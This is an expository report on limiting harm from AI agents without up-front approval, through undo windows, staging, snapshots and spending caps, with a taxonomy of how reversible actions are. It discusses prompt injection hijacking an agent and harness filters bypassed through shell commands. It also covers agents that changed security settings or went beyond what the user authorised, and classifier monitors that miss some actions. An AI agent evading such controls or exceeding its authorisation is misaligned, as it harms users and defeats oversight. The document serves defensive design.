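# Undo windows, staged execution and spending caps as alternatives to asking an AI agent's user for approval first

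## Why limit harm instead of asking first

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a mailbox or a payment card. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent sends the message or places the order itself, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read the output. The usual safeguard is to show the user the pending action and wait for approval. This protects users only if they read the request, and the evidence that they do is poor.

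Other designs let the agent act without asking first and limit the harm it can do. The system may delay a message so the sender can cancel it, keep edits apart from the real files until someone releases them, save an earlier state to restore, or refuse to spend more than a fixed sum. How many approval requests these designs can replace depends mostly on which actions the system can make recoverable.

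### How an agent acts

Suppose an office assistant can read mail, edit files, send messages and buy things. On Monday morning, its user asks it to answer the overnight mail, update the budget sheet and reorder toner. The assistant's model receives this request along with a description of each tool. It can't act on the mailbox directly, so it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a message's address and body. A separate program, the harness, runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents, where one session can run to hundreds of rounds, all with the user's own privileges on the machine.

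Every call passes through the harness, so it is the natural place for controls. The harness can run a call, delay it, refuse it, or stop and ask. Stopping to ask is called pre-approval, and it means a person must allow the action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started out this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings at the time required the user to approve every file write and every shell command. An office assistant with the same settings would ask its user at least forty questions to handle forty overnight e-mails.

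### What people do with approval prompts

People who see many approval prompts tend to allow them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most-quoted figure, that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This approval rate does not directly measure errors. If one prompt in 200 hid a harmful command and a perfectly careful user refused exactly those, that user would still approve 99.5% of prompts.

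Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that users review whole plans more carefully than single commands, though plans may simply deserve refusal more often.

Measuring whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires a prompt with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

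There are reasons to hold the absolute level loosely. The testers worked in a throwaway environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them careless, while knowing that someone was evaluating them should have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also ran the study in support of a product that replaces the prompts. The decline over a session is harder to put down to low stakes, since the stakes were as low at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. (Testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the quicker clickers from the start.)

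Many users also turn off the questions. Anthropic reports in the same post that 62% of users have either turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the harmful actions were auto-approved, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). These counts don't give a failure rate, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong. They suggest that when asking fails, it is more often because nobody saw a question than because the question was uninformative.

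More attention would not have helped much with the 31 uninformative prompts. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes leftover build products in one workspace but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another, where the Makefile differs. The command's text is the same in both, so a user can't tell from it which will happen. The office assistant's messages are easier to judge because the user can read the recipient and the body, but a request to run the spreadsheet's update macro doesn't show what the macro will do.

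One response is to have a program check the agent's actions instead of a person. Anthropic's auto mode puts a classifier, itself a language model, in front of risky calls. It blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers mostly approved, and it performed equally well however long the session ran. But it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. Some harmful actions will therefore run whether a person or a program does the approving, so the system also needs a way to deal with them afterwards. Auto mode already relies on one for edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control.

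### Judging the result instead

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the alternative in general terms. Its example is an assistant much like the one above, whose user wants an important e-mail to go to the boss, but the model sends a sensitive one to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues call the usual remedy "pre-facto validation", in which a human checks the proposed code or action before it runs. They propose "post-facto validation", in which the action runs and the human then judges the result. They argue that people find outcomes much easier to assess than code, and compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that for something like an audit report, people would rather check the process.

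Letting an agent act without approval is acceptable only if a bad action does little harm, so the proposal relies on undo and damage confinement. Undo lets the user reverse an action, for instance by deleting a Slack message the agent posted. When an action can't be undone, damage confinement limits the worst harm it can do. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to their bank account, or let it read email but not send any.

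GoEx, the runtime they built around these ideas, gets its undo in two ways:

- *Reversal.* The runtime looks for a matching reverse call in a table. If the table has none, it prompts the language model to write one, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues admit that this guarantees nothing; their stated philosophy is to let the model be wrong at most once. Developers who need more can fill the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls that they know to be reversible.
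- *Versioning.* For a database, the runtime holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. For files, it uses the version control system Git. This gives a real guarantee, at a higher cost in performance.

GoEx confines potential harm by working out from the user's request which service the task needs and releasing only that service's credential. For a request to send a Slack message, it releases the Slack credential but not the bank's.

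Patil and colleagues argue that outcomes are easier to judge, but they offer only a design and working code and do not test the claim in an experiment. The user still has to check the result while undo is possible, but one look at the finished budget sheet can replace thirty questions about cells.

The preference for undo is much older than language models. Computer scientists were building recovery and reversal into interactive programming systems by the early 1980s. In 2007 the interface designer Aza Raskin turned the preference into a rule in his A List Apart article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argued that after enough "are you sure?" boxes, people close a window and click "Okay" out of habit, before they think. In his view, a more prominent warning makes people hurry to dismiss it, and a warning that demands effort, such as typing the name of the thing to be deleted,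 draws attention to the typing and away from the decision. His model of good design was Gmail, which deleted a conversation at once, offered a link to undo the deletion, and kept the message in the trash as a further safeguard. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, claims never to have seen anyone click "No" on a confirmation box and be grateful for it.

Both pieces argue from experience, and Anthropic's planted prompts fit their prediction well, but their argument only partly applies to agents. Someone who closes the wrong window usually notices within a second or two, while a user whose assistant sent the wrong attachment at 3 a.m. may not know that any message went out. Raskin's examples are also deletions inside a program that keeps its own copy, whereas an agent also acts on other people's inboxes and bank accounts.

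### When the agent follows someone else's instructions

Besides making mistakes, an agent can be turned against its user. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. In OpenAI's example, which is nearly the same as the Monday-morning task, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight e-mail, and a message from an attacker tricks the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them off. In a post on hardening its Atlas browser, OpenAI notes that a hijacked browser agent could also forward a sensitive e-mail, send money, or edit and delete files in the cloud.

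Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. For its August 2026 post, Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Zero in 720 is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 0.4%, but ten repeats of one scenario are hardly independent, and treating the 72 scenarios as the sample puts the bound nearer 4%. The attacks were also tuned against an older Claude model, and a real attacker can tune against the current one. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI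 said in December 2025 that such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved.

A sensible design therefore assumes that an attack will sometimes work. In its guidance on designing agents, OpenAI concludes that filtering what the agent reads is not enough, and that the system should limit the impact of manipulation even when some attacks succeed. The test for every mechanism in the following chapters is whether it still limits the harm when the agent does whatever an attacker's text tells it to do.

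If an attacker controls the agent, the attacker can make any call the agent can make. If the agent can release its own staged changes, the attacker can add a line to the malicious e-mail telling it to do so. The same goes for a tool that skips a delay, deletes a saved state or raises a spending limit. Safeguards the agent can bypass this way may catch honest mistakes, but they only add a step for an attacker. So the power to commit (to make staged changes real or visible to others), to cancel, or to raise a limit has to lie outside the agent's reach, with the user or with a program the model can't control. This includes cancelling because a hijacked agent will not cancel its own theft. The notice that something is waiting needs the same protection, because an assistant that can archive e-mail can hide a notice sent by e-mail.

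This standard is demanding, and ordinary setups fail it. In some of the cases Zhong and colleagues collected, the harness let agents write anywhere in the project, and the agents used this access to change the editor's security settings. An agent can also delete Git's history, because Git keeps it in an ordinary folder. Zhong and colleagues responded by building a filesystem in which the agent cannot commit or abort its own changes.

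GoEx gives only partial protection against a hijacked model. An open database transaction still protects the user if only the user can close it, and so does a table of reverse calls if developers filled it in beforehand. A reverse call that the model writes on the spot does not, since a hijacked model can write one that restores nothing. The credential check depends on the user's request, which the attacker's e-mail cannot alter, so the model cannot use the bank key. But a request to "answer my mail" gives the model access to the mailbox, which contains the user's bank statements.

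Pre-approval gives only partial protection against an attacker. In a well-built harness, the agent cannot press the approve button, but the user may be judging a command that the attacker wrote. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, but a user answering the fiftieth prompt of the day has no such filter.

A mechanism that passes the test also covers the agent's honest mistakes, because an attacker could have ordered the same calls. There are four broad ways to build one. A system can delay an action, by holding a message for an undo window in which the user can cancel it or by placing a hold on a payment before the money moves. It can stage the action, keeping edits apart from the real files and outgoing messages in a queue called an outbox until someone other than the agent commits them. It can reverse the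 action, either by rolling back to a snapshot (a saved state of the files or the machine) or, once the effect has reached other people, by taking a compensating action such as refunding a charge. And it can cap the action, with a spending cap that blocks further use past a set amount or a sandbox that walls off files and networks, so that the loss is limited even if nobody notices in time.

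## Which agent actions can be undone

Undo works differently for a spreadsheet cell, an e-mail and a payment, so the right safeguard depends on the action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five levels, from no effect to irreversible. The classification below borrows heavily from theirs but puts delays and spending limits in separate classes, because both can protect a user even when an action can't be undone.

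### Six classes

- *Read-only.* The action changes nothing, such as searching the mailbox for an invoice. To test for this class, check that everything outside the agent's own memory is the same after the call, and that the agent has learned nothing that would do harm if it got out.
- *Restorable from a saved state.* An edit to the budget sheet belongs here if an earlier version exists. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.
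- *Delayable before release.* A reply can wait ten minutes in an outbox. The action passes the test if the agent can carry on with its task in the meantime and someone other than the agent can cancel. An agent haggling over a price fails, because it can't learn the other side's answer without sending the offer.
- *Compensable afterwards.* A hotel booking with free cancellation is the standard case. The test is whether a known further action leads to a state the user accepts as good enough, at a cost known in advance.
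- *Limitable in amount only.* Nobody refunds a non-refundable ticket or a paid database look-up, but the harm comes in units that a system can count. If it can refuse the next unit, a cap of $200 keeps the loss to $200.
- *Irreversible.* No available step removes the effect, and a single occurrence may be too many. Examples are sending bank statements to a stranger and erasing the only copy of a file.

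Delaying an action helps only until it is released, so a delayable action also needs a class that applies after release. Once released, an order for toner is compensable, but most e-mails are irreversible. When a call has several effects, Waghmare and Sufi class it by the worst of them, and they treat any call they can't identify as irreversible.

Classifying each call as reversible or not doesn't establish whether a whole task can be undone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, and the user is left with a non-refundable flight.

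Trofimov and Novikov also object to putting actions on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deleting the same file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but adding ten to a balance twice adds twenty. This difference matters when a call times out and the harness must decide whether to repeat it. A single scale is less of a problem when deciding whether to ask the user first.

### Why the same action can change class

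If a deleted file goes to a trash folder, the user can restore it until the folder empties automatically. If the agent can also empty the trash, the deletion counts as irreversible. A file deleted from a colleague's drive may be recoverable only by the colleague.

An agent's edit can also become harder to undo over time because other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, then changed a different paragraph, as a colleague might, before trying to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later change in all four test files. A procedure that first checked whether the file had changed since the agent's edit left the file as it was, with the agent's edit still in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit, but it could not do so when both edits touched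 the same line.

Undo also failed in Waghmare and Sufi's test with Git. The documented undo for a commit moves the branch back by one step, so once a colleague had committed on top of the agent's work, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi built these small tests to expose particular failures, so the results don't give a failure rate. But they do show that a harness can't class an edit as restorable once and assume it will stay restorable.

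Whether publishing a package (a bundle of code that others install from a public registry) can be undone depends more on who has a copy. Before the upload, the package is a file on the user's disk, and the harness can hold the upload. Afterwards, the registry has a copy too, and withdrawing it is subject to the registry operator's rules. Once other people have installed the package, removing it from the registry does not delete their copies.

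Trofimov and Novikov call this pattern "phantom compensation". In their example, a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. The withdrawal succeeds but doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. They conclude that the only enforceable protection is to control whether and when outsiders can see the action. A published package can still be recovered if nobody has downloaded it, though its publisher may have no way of knowing whether anyone has.

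Reading a password is harder to classify. It changes no files, but an agent cannot "unread" a secret, as Zhong and colleagues put it. A rule that only separates reading from writing would therefore wrongly treat it as safe. The harm usually comes when the agent sends the password somewhere. That leak is compensable if the user learns of it in time to change the password before anyone uses it, but a leaked medical record has no similar remedy.

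Whether a read is dangerous depends on what the agent can do next. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard around this idea. Once a session has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send information out as irreversible, unless all its destinations are on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where the harness would have stopped to ask for approval. They could tie the harm to a particular action in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have stopped all of them, while a rule that asked before every write would have stopped 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treats a web page request as a possible leak, since the address can carry data to an attacker's site.

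Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Better classification put the questions in more useful places, but reducing their number would require making some of the actions that trigger them recoverable.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The most reassuring figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports that only 0.8% of agent actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which outside developers use to access its models, and had Claude classify each one from the surrounding text, about 8,000 of which appeared irreversible.

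The figure has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic lists. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, for privacy reasons, and could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and a long task with hundreds of small file edits counts for more than a short task that sends one letter. Claude also had to judge whether actions could be undone from text that often doesn't show whether a deleted file has a backup. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an e-mail to a customer, which an undo window could sometimes stop. The share of actions that no mechanism can help with may therefore be below 0.8%.

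A small share of calls can still affect most tasks. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a session of 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible actions on average, and if these were spread evenly, about 80% of such sessions would contain at least one. In practice they must cluster, because a coding session may have none while an assistant that answers forty e-mails takes one irreversible action per reply.

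The data run only to early 2026, and the share may be rising. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 published agent tools, found that tools for acting on the world, rather than looking things up or reasoning, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, it estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent called the tool.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, which give a much worse picture. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. They based their impact figures on 207 reports, 158 of confirmed harm and 49 of demonstrated attacks. The other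 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable: 23% were total losses and 17% partial ones. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy. Zhong and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the agent had done. Overwriting and other writes made up 44%, deletion 39%, and leaks of secrets 17%. (That the partial losses and the leaks both come to 17% is a coincidence.)

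Both sets of figures can be right, because Anthropic sampled all actions and Zhong and colleagues sampled reported harm. If both figures described the same agents, with irreversible actions making up 0.8% of all actions but 40% of reported harms, each irreversible action would be about 83 times as likely as any other action to be reported. That is quite plausible, since a user who gets a file back with one command has little reason to report the loss.

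The figure of 83 is only an illustration, because the two studies also measured different things. Anthropic had Claude judge what kind of action each call was, while Zhong and colleagues recorded how each incident ended. A call that deletes a folder may look routine but turn out to be permanent because nobody had a backup.

More than four in five of the harmful operations were writes or deletions. Zhong and colleagues' examples of permanent loss include personal data with no backup and work not yet committed to Git, both of which could have been restored from a copy saved outside the agent's reach. Such a copy would not have undone the leaks, which can also be the hardest harm to notice. Most users saw the damage at once, but in 8% of the cases where awareness was known, the affected user never found out. These cases typically involved stolen credentials.

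### How a system learns an action's class

Developers can rarely look up whether an agent's action is recoverable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, chosen for their technical detail. Of these, 40 clearly explained how tool access works, but only 2 clearly explained recovery. Undisclosed recovery features may exist, but developers can't rely on them.

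#### Labels from the tool's developer

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's developer attach short labels called hints. The four hints indicate whether the tool modifies anything (read-only), whether the modification destroys something or only adds to it (destructive), whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool with no hints counts as destructive.

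Destructive and irreversible are different properties. Sending an e-mail destroys nothing, but the sender can't take it back. Deleting a file is destructive, but the file can be restored from a snapshot. The hints also can't express a refund or an undo window. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their own levels, 118 differed from the labels they had drafted themselves. For 20 tools, a harness that followed the hints would have skipped an approval that the drafted labels required.

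Their labels are not definitive either. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, with an AI system suggesting most of the ratings, and rated 148. He agreed with the draft label on 75 and chose a more severe level for 67. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but he used that level only twice in the whole review. Part of the disagreement was over whether to assume that outsiders might have seen a change, which nobody can settle from a tool's description.

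*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). Of the 194 servers that offered these 2,766 tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default settings of 41 open-source programs and toolkits that run MCP tools, and found that 39 ignored the destructive hint even when it was present.

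A hijacked agent can't rewrite a tool's hints, so hints from a trustworthy developer remain reliable after a prompt injection. But a malicious server can label its deletion tool read-only, so MCP requires programs to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. MCP's maintainers add that a label on one tool can't describe the risk of a whole session. For example, an e-mail search is harmless on its own but can be the first step in stealing data if the agent can also send data out.

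#### Rules

Rules can depend on the details of a call as well as the tool's name. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend rules that recognise narrow, known-safe forms, because a rule that only checks for dangerous words will miss some.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules to look for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. A step with an exact reverse scores *w*, that person's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1. A step that can only be compensated for scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), and an irreversible step scores 0. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the harness refuses anything under 0.8. If a booking's cancellation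 entry had a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.3, the booking would score 0.665, and the agent could not make it.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks with six models. On airline tasks, four of the six completed more work, gaining 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all three kinds of task, results improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task. On retail tasks, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 unguarded to 0.213 guarded. They also tried a critic, a language model that judges whether a call fits the user's intent. The rules scored higher than the critic for all six models on airline tasks, but lower for five of the six on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the experiment is better evidence of how refusals reduce task completion than of how much safety they add.

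#### Model judgement

A language model can classify actions that no rule covers. Yao and colleagues had two models read the source code of 366 tools and decide which were destructive, and the models agreed with each other on 89%. Two people then classified a sample without seeing the models' answers, and their labels matched the models' on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had called an action destructive that the people thought reversible or harmless. Errors of that kind lead to extra prompts but no damage, though five cases are very few to generalize from.

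Reading source code in advance is also easier than judging a live call, because the judge of a live call may see text that an attacker wrote. Live verdicts can also flip between allowing and blocking the same action. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, checks for flips by running its action classifier repeatedly on the same test case, and found that they usually meant the policy or the prompt was too vague. A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the labels before deployment, have a person check them, and keep them fixed while the agent runs.

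#### Learning from experience

Researchers worked on reversibility long before language models could call tools. In classical planning, an action is reversible if further actions can lead back to the starting state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, tried to estimate reversibility from experience. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to return the system to its starting state, and used that policy's estimated chance of success to stop the main policy from entering states it could not return from. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated which of two states tends to come first. If vases are observed whole before they are broken but never afterwards, breaking one is probably irreversible.

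These methods need many attempts in a setting where mistakes do little harm. An AI office assistant can't send a thousand e-mails just to learn that sending one can't be undone. Later work kept the idea that reversibility is a matter of degree, and Kang and colleagues cite both papers as forerunners of their score.

### When one command has many effects

A tool that moves an e-mail to a folder has one main effect, so one label can fit it. A shell tool runs any command the agent writes, so its label would have to cover everything from listing a folder to wiping a disk. Some harnesses therefore try to classify commands using rules based on their text. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 of these rules in VS Code Copilot, spread over about 5,600 lines of code, and 120 in Codex.

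These filters still miss some destructive commands. One that blocks the usual deletion command, `rm`, must also block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. Routine-looking commands such as `make clean` can also do damage. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and erased the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as that directory. Filters that missed a command's real effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. In 77, shell commands bypassed the harness's restrictions on the agent's built-in tools, for example by using `cat` to read a file that the file-reading tool had refused to open.

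A single command can also fall into several classes. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, an everyday command for compiling a program, on a project with a malicious dependency. The compiled files are easy to discard. The dependency also changes the user's shell configuration, which can be restored only if a backup covered files outside the project folder. It also reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and once the key gets out, the leak can't be undone.

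This is a problem for proposals that classify actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 and claims that the agent's set of tools determines this ratio before the task begins. That may work for an assistant with only a calendar and a mailbox, but if the tools include a shell, the same set allows almost any ratio.

A harness can treat every unfamiliar command as irreversible, but this brings back the constant prompts. The alternative is to classify a command's effects where they occur, rather than the command itself. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS, for example, is a filesystem that holds back every change, whichever command made it, and prompts the user only before a command reads a protected file. If network access is also blocked, the effects of even an unknown command can be undone.

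### Fifteen actions of an office assistant

The table applies to an assistant that cannot alter saved copies or release its own held actions. If an entry lists two classes, the second applies after the action is released.

| Action | Class | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for an invoice | Read-only | The results contain a password or another secret |
| Open a web page | Read-only | The address contains private data, which the site's owner then receives |
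| Edit the budget sheet | Restorable | A colleague edits the same cells or acts on the new figures |
| Move an e-mail to another folder | Restorable | A mail rule forwards everything in that folder to an outsider |
| Delete a file | Restorable | The trash folder empties itself, or the agent can empty it |
| Run the spreadsheet's update macro | Irreversible until someone knows its effects | A sandbox with saved files and no network access makes it restorable |
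| Send an e-mail | Delayable, then irreversible | An urgent message leaves no time for a delay |
| Post in the team chat | Delayable, then irreversible | Deleting the post works if nobody has read it |
| Share a folder through a public link | Delayable, then irreversible | Closing the link works if nobody has opened it |
| Send a calendar invitation | Delayable, then compensable | Guests buy non-refundable travel for the meeting |
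| Order toner | Delayable, then compensable | The return period ends |
| Book a hotel room with free cancellation | Compensable | The cancellation deadline passes |
| Buy a non-refundable train ticket | Limitable in amount only | The seller allows a short period for cancelling |
| Make paid database look-ups | Limitable in amount only | The agent can raise its own limit, which removes the protection |
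| Read a stored password | Irreversible | Changing the password in time makes a leak compensable |

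## Delayed sending and deletion with an undo option

When a Gmail user clicks Send, Gmail holds the message for a few seconds, and clicking Undo during that time stops it from being sent. The feature is therefore a delayed send, as Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains. The default delay is 5 seconds, and Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists 10, 20 and 30 seconds as the other choices. Google meant the feature for people who have second thoughts immediately after sending. According to Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015), it began as an experimental feature and became an ordinary setting in June 2015, switched off by default for anyone who hadn't used the experimental version.

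An agent's user usually hasn't seen the message when the timer starts, so an undo window of a few seconds helps them much less than it helps someone who wrote the message themselves. A longer window can still protect the user, as long as the agent can't control the timer.

### How the timer works

Suppose the harness gives each of the office assistant's e-mails a ten-minute window.

1. *Queue.* The agent calls the send tool. The harness puts the message in the outbox, freezes its text, recipients and attachments, and returns "queued until 9:14" to the agent. If it returned "sent", the agent might carry on as though the recipient already had the message.
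2. *Timer.* The harness records the release time where the agent can't change it.
3. *Notice.* The harness shows the user the recipients, the text and the time left, beside a cancel button.
4. *Cancellation.* If the user cancels, the harness removes the message and informs the agent. The agent's task is still unfinished, so it may simply write the message again. The harness should refuse further messages to that recipient until the user has explained what was wrong.
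5. *Release.* If the time runs out, the harness sends the message.

Steps 4 and 5 can conflict when the user clicks undo in the last second. The harness has to choose between sending and cancelling before it starts either, or it may report a cancellation for a message that has already been sent. A crash just after release is harder to handle, because the mail service has the message but the harness has no confirmation, and trying again could send a duplicate. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, uses this kind of failure in its main study, where the fault occurs after a change has taken effect but before the acknowledgement arrives. Giving each message a unique identifier lets a service that supports such identifiers discard the duplicate.

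The computer running the harness may also be asleep when the timer runs out. If the harness sent every overdue message on waking, the user would never have had a chance to cancel some of them, so it should restart their undo windows instead.

With an undo window, the agent sends a message unless the user cancels it, whereas with an approval prompt, it waits until the user agrees. An undo window saves the user from approving, say, forty emails one by one in a morning, but it gives no protection to a user who isn't paying attention.

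### What a window is worth

An undo window prevents an error only if the user looks at the notice and spots the error in time. Let *a* be the probability that the user looks, and *F*(*w*) the probability that a user who looks spots the error within *w* minutes. The user then catches a share *a* × *F*(*w*) of errors.

As an illustration, suppose noticing times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Under this distribution, the chance of spotting a still-unnoticed error in the next minute is always the same, however long the user has already had. The formula is *F*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*w*/10), which gives these results:

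| Window | Errors caught if every user looks | Errors caught if half of users look |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 30 seconds | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 48% |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 49.9% |

Gmail's longest setting would catch about one error in twenty. A half-hour window would catch nearly all of them, and extending it to an hour would add little. No window can catch more than the share *a*. The limit is probably lower than *a*, because some errors aren't visible in the message. For example, a reply that quotes the wrong total from the budget sheet looks fine to anyone who doesn't remember the right one.

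Every message has to wait, including the correct ones. Suppose a share *p* of messages is wrong, catching an error saves an amount *L*, and each minute of delay costs *c* per message. The net benefit per message is then

*p* × *a* × *F*(*w*) × *L* − *c* × *w*.

With exponential noticing times of mean *m*, the best window is *m* × ln(*paL* / *cm*), or zero if *paL* is no larger than *cm*. If one e-mail in 100 is wrong, catching it saves $50 and each minute of delay costs one cent, the best window is about 16 minutes for a user who always looks and zero for a user who looks one time in five. So when users rarely look, lengthening the window is the wrong response unless they would look later. Assuming a steady cost per minute is crude, since a newsletter can wait overnight without harm but a reply about a meeting in five minutes can't wait.

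The formula also allows a rough comparison with asking first. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous one. With the illustrative noticing times, a window would catch that share of errors after about a minute and a half if every user looked, and after about 11 minutes if one in five did. (Judging a shell command and spotting a misaddressed e-mail are different tasks, so this shows only that an undo window doesn't need very attentive users to match a prompt that people mostly click through.)

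### Recall after delivery

Unlike undo send, Outlook's message recall and the "delete for everyone" option in chat apps are requests to remove a message that has already been delivered. Whether this succeeds depends on the recipient's mail system or app and on what the recipient has done in the meantime. According to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, Gmail users there have no way to recall an e-mail once the undo window has closed.

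Recall works only if the user notices the mistake before the recipient reads the message. If both times are exponentially distributed, with means *m* for the user and *r* for the recipient, the user is first with probability *r* / (*m* + *r*). With *m* still at 10 minutes, and assuming that recall always works on unread messages, the user is first 75% of the time if a colleague takes 30 minutes on average to open mail, but only 9% of the time if the colleague takes one minute. If the recipient is an attacker whose program copies attachments as they arrive, recall is practically useless. Holding the message for 30 minutes before sending it lets the user catch 95% of mistakes in all three cases, because the recipient has nothing to read until the delay ends.

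These figures overstate how well recall works, because the first lines of the message may already have appeared in a phone notification, or a mail rule may have forwarded a copy. The recall itself can also draw attention to the message. A recall button therefore doesn't justify classing a sent e-mail as reversible.

### What people do with a delay

The evidence on human behaviour comes from people's own social media posts. In *A field trial of privacy nudges for facebook*, Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014) followed 28 Facebook users for six weeks and tested two changes to the site. One delayed each post briefly, and participants' reactions suggested that the delay can be both beneficial and annoying. The other reminded users of who would see the post, which prevented unintended disclosures without much burden. An undo notice for an agent's e-mail should probably show the recipients at least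 as prominently as the countdown.

*Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, by Wang, Leon and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot of the timer, run in the summer of 2012. The 21 participants used the ordinary Facebook interface for about eleven days and then one of three modified versions for about twelve. Seven of them got a ten-second countdown after clicking Post, with buttons to cancel, edit or post at once. Several used the time to fix typos or soften the wording. One man found the timer "at times annoying and at times handy", and said he cancelled posts that he didn't need to make. He also believed he was posting less often, though the logs showed no change.

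Those seven participants made 249 posts before the timer and 108 with it, but one man accounts for 97 of the 141-post drop. His instances of sensitive content also fell from ten to none, and he said the timer had made him see that some posts were unnecessary. However, a software fault had temporarily stopped some posts from appearing, and he complained that the application "was eating my posts". The pilot can't separate the timer's effect from the fault's. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and claimed no causal effect. Some participants across the three groups said they had begun to ignore the new features after several days, which is a bad sign for *a* in a tool that people use every day.

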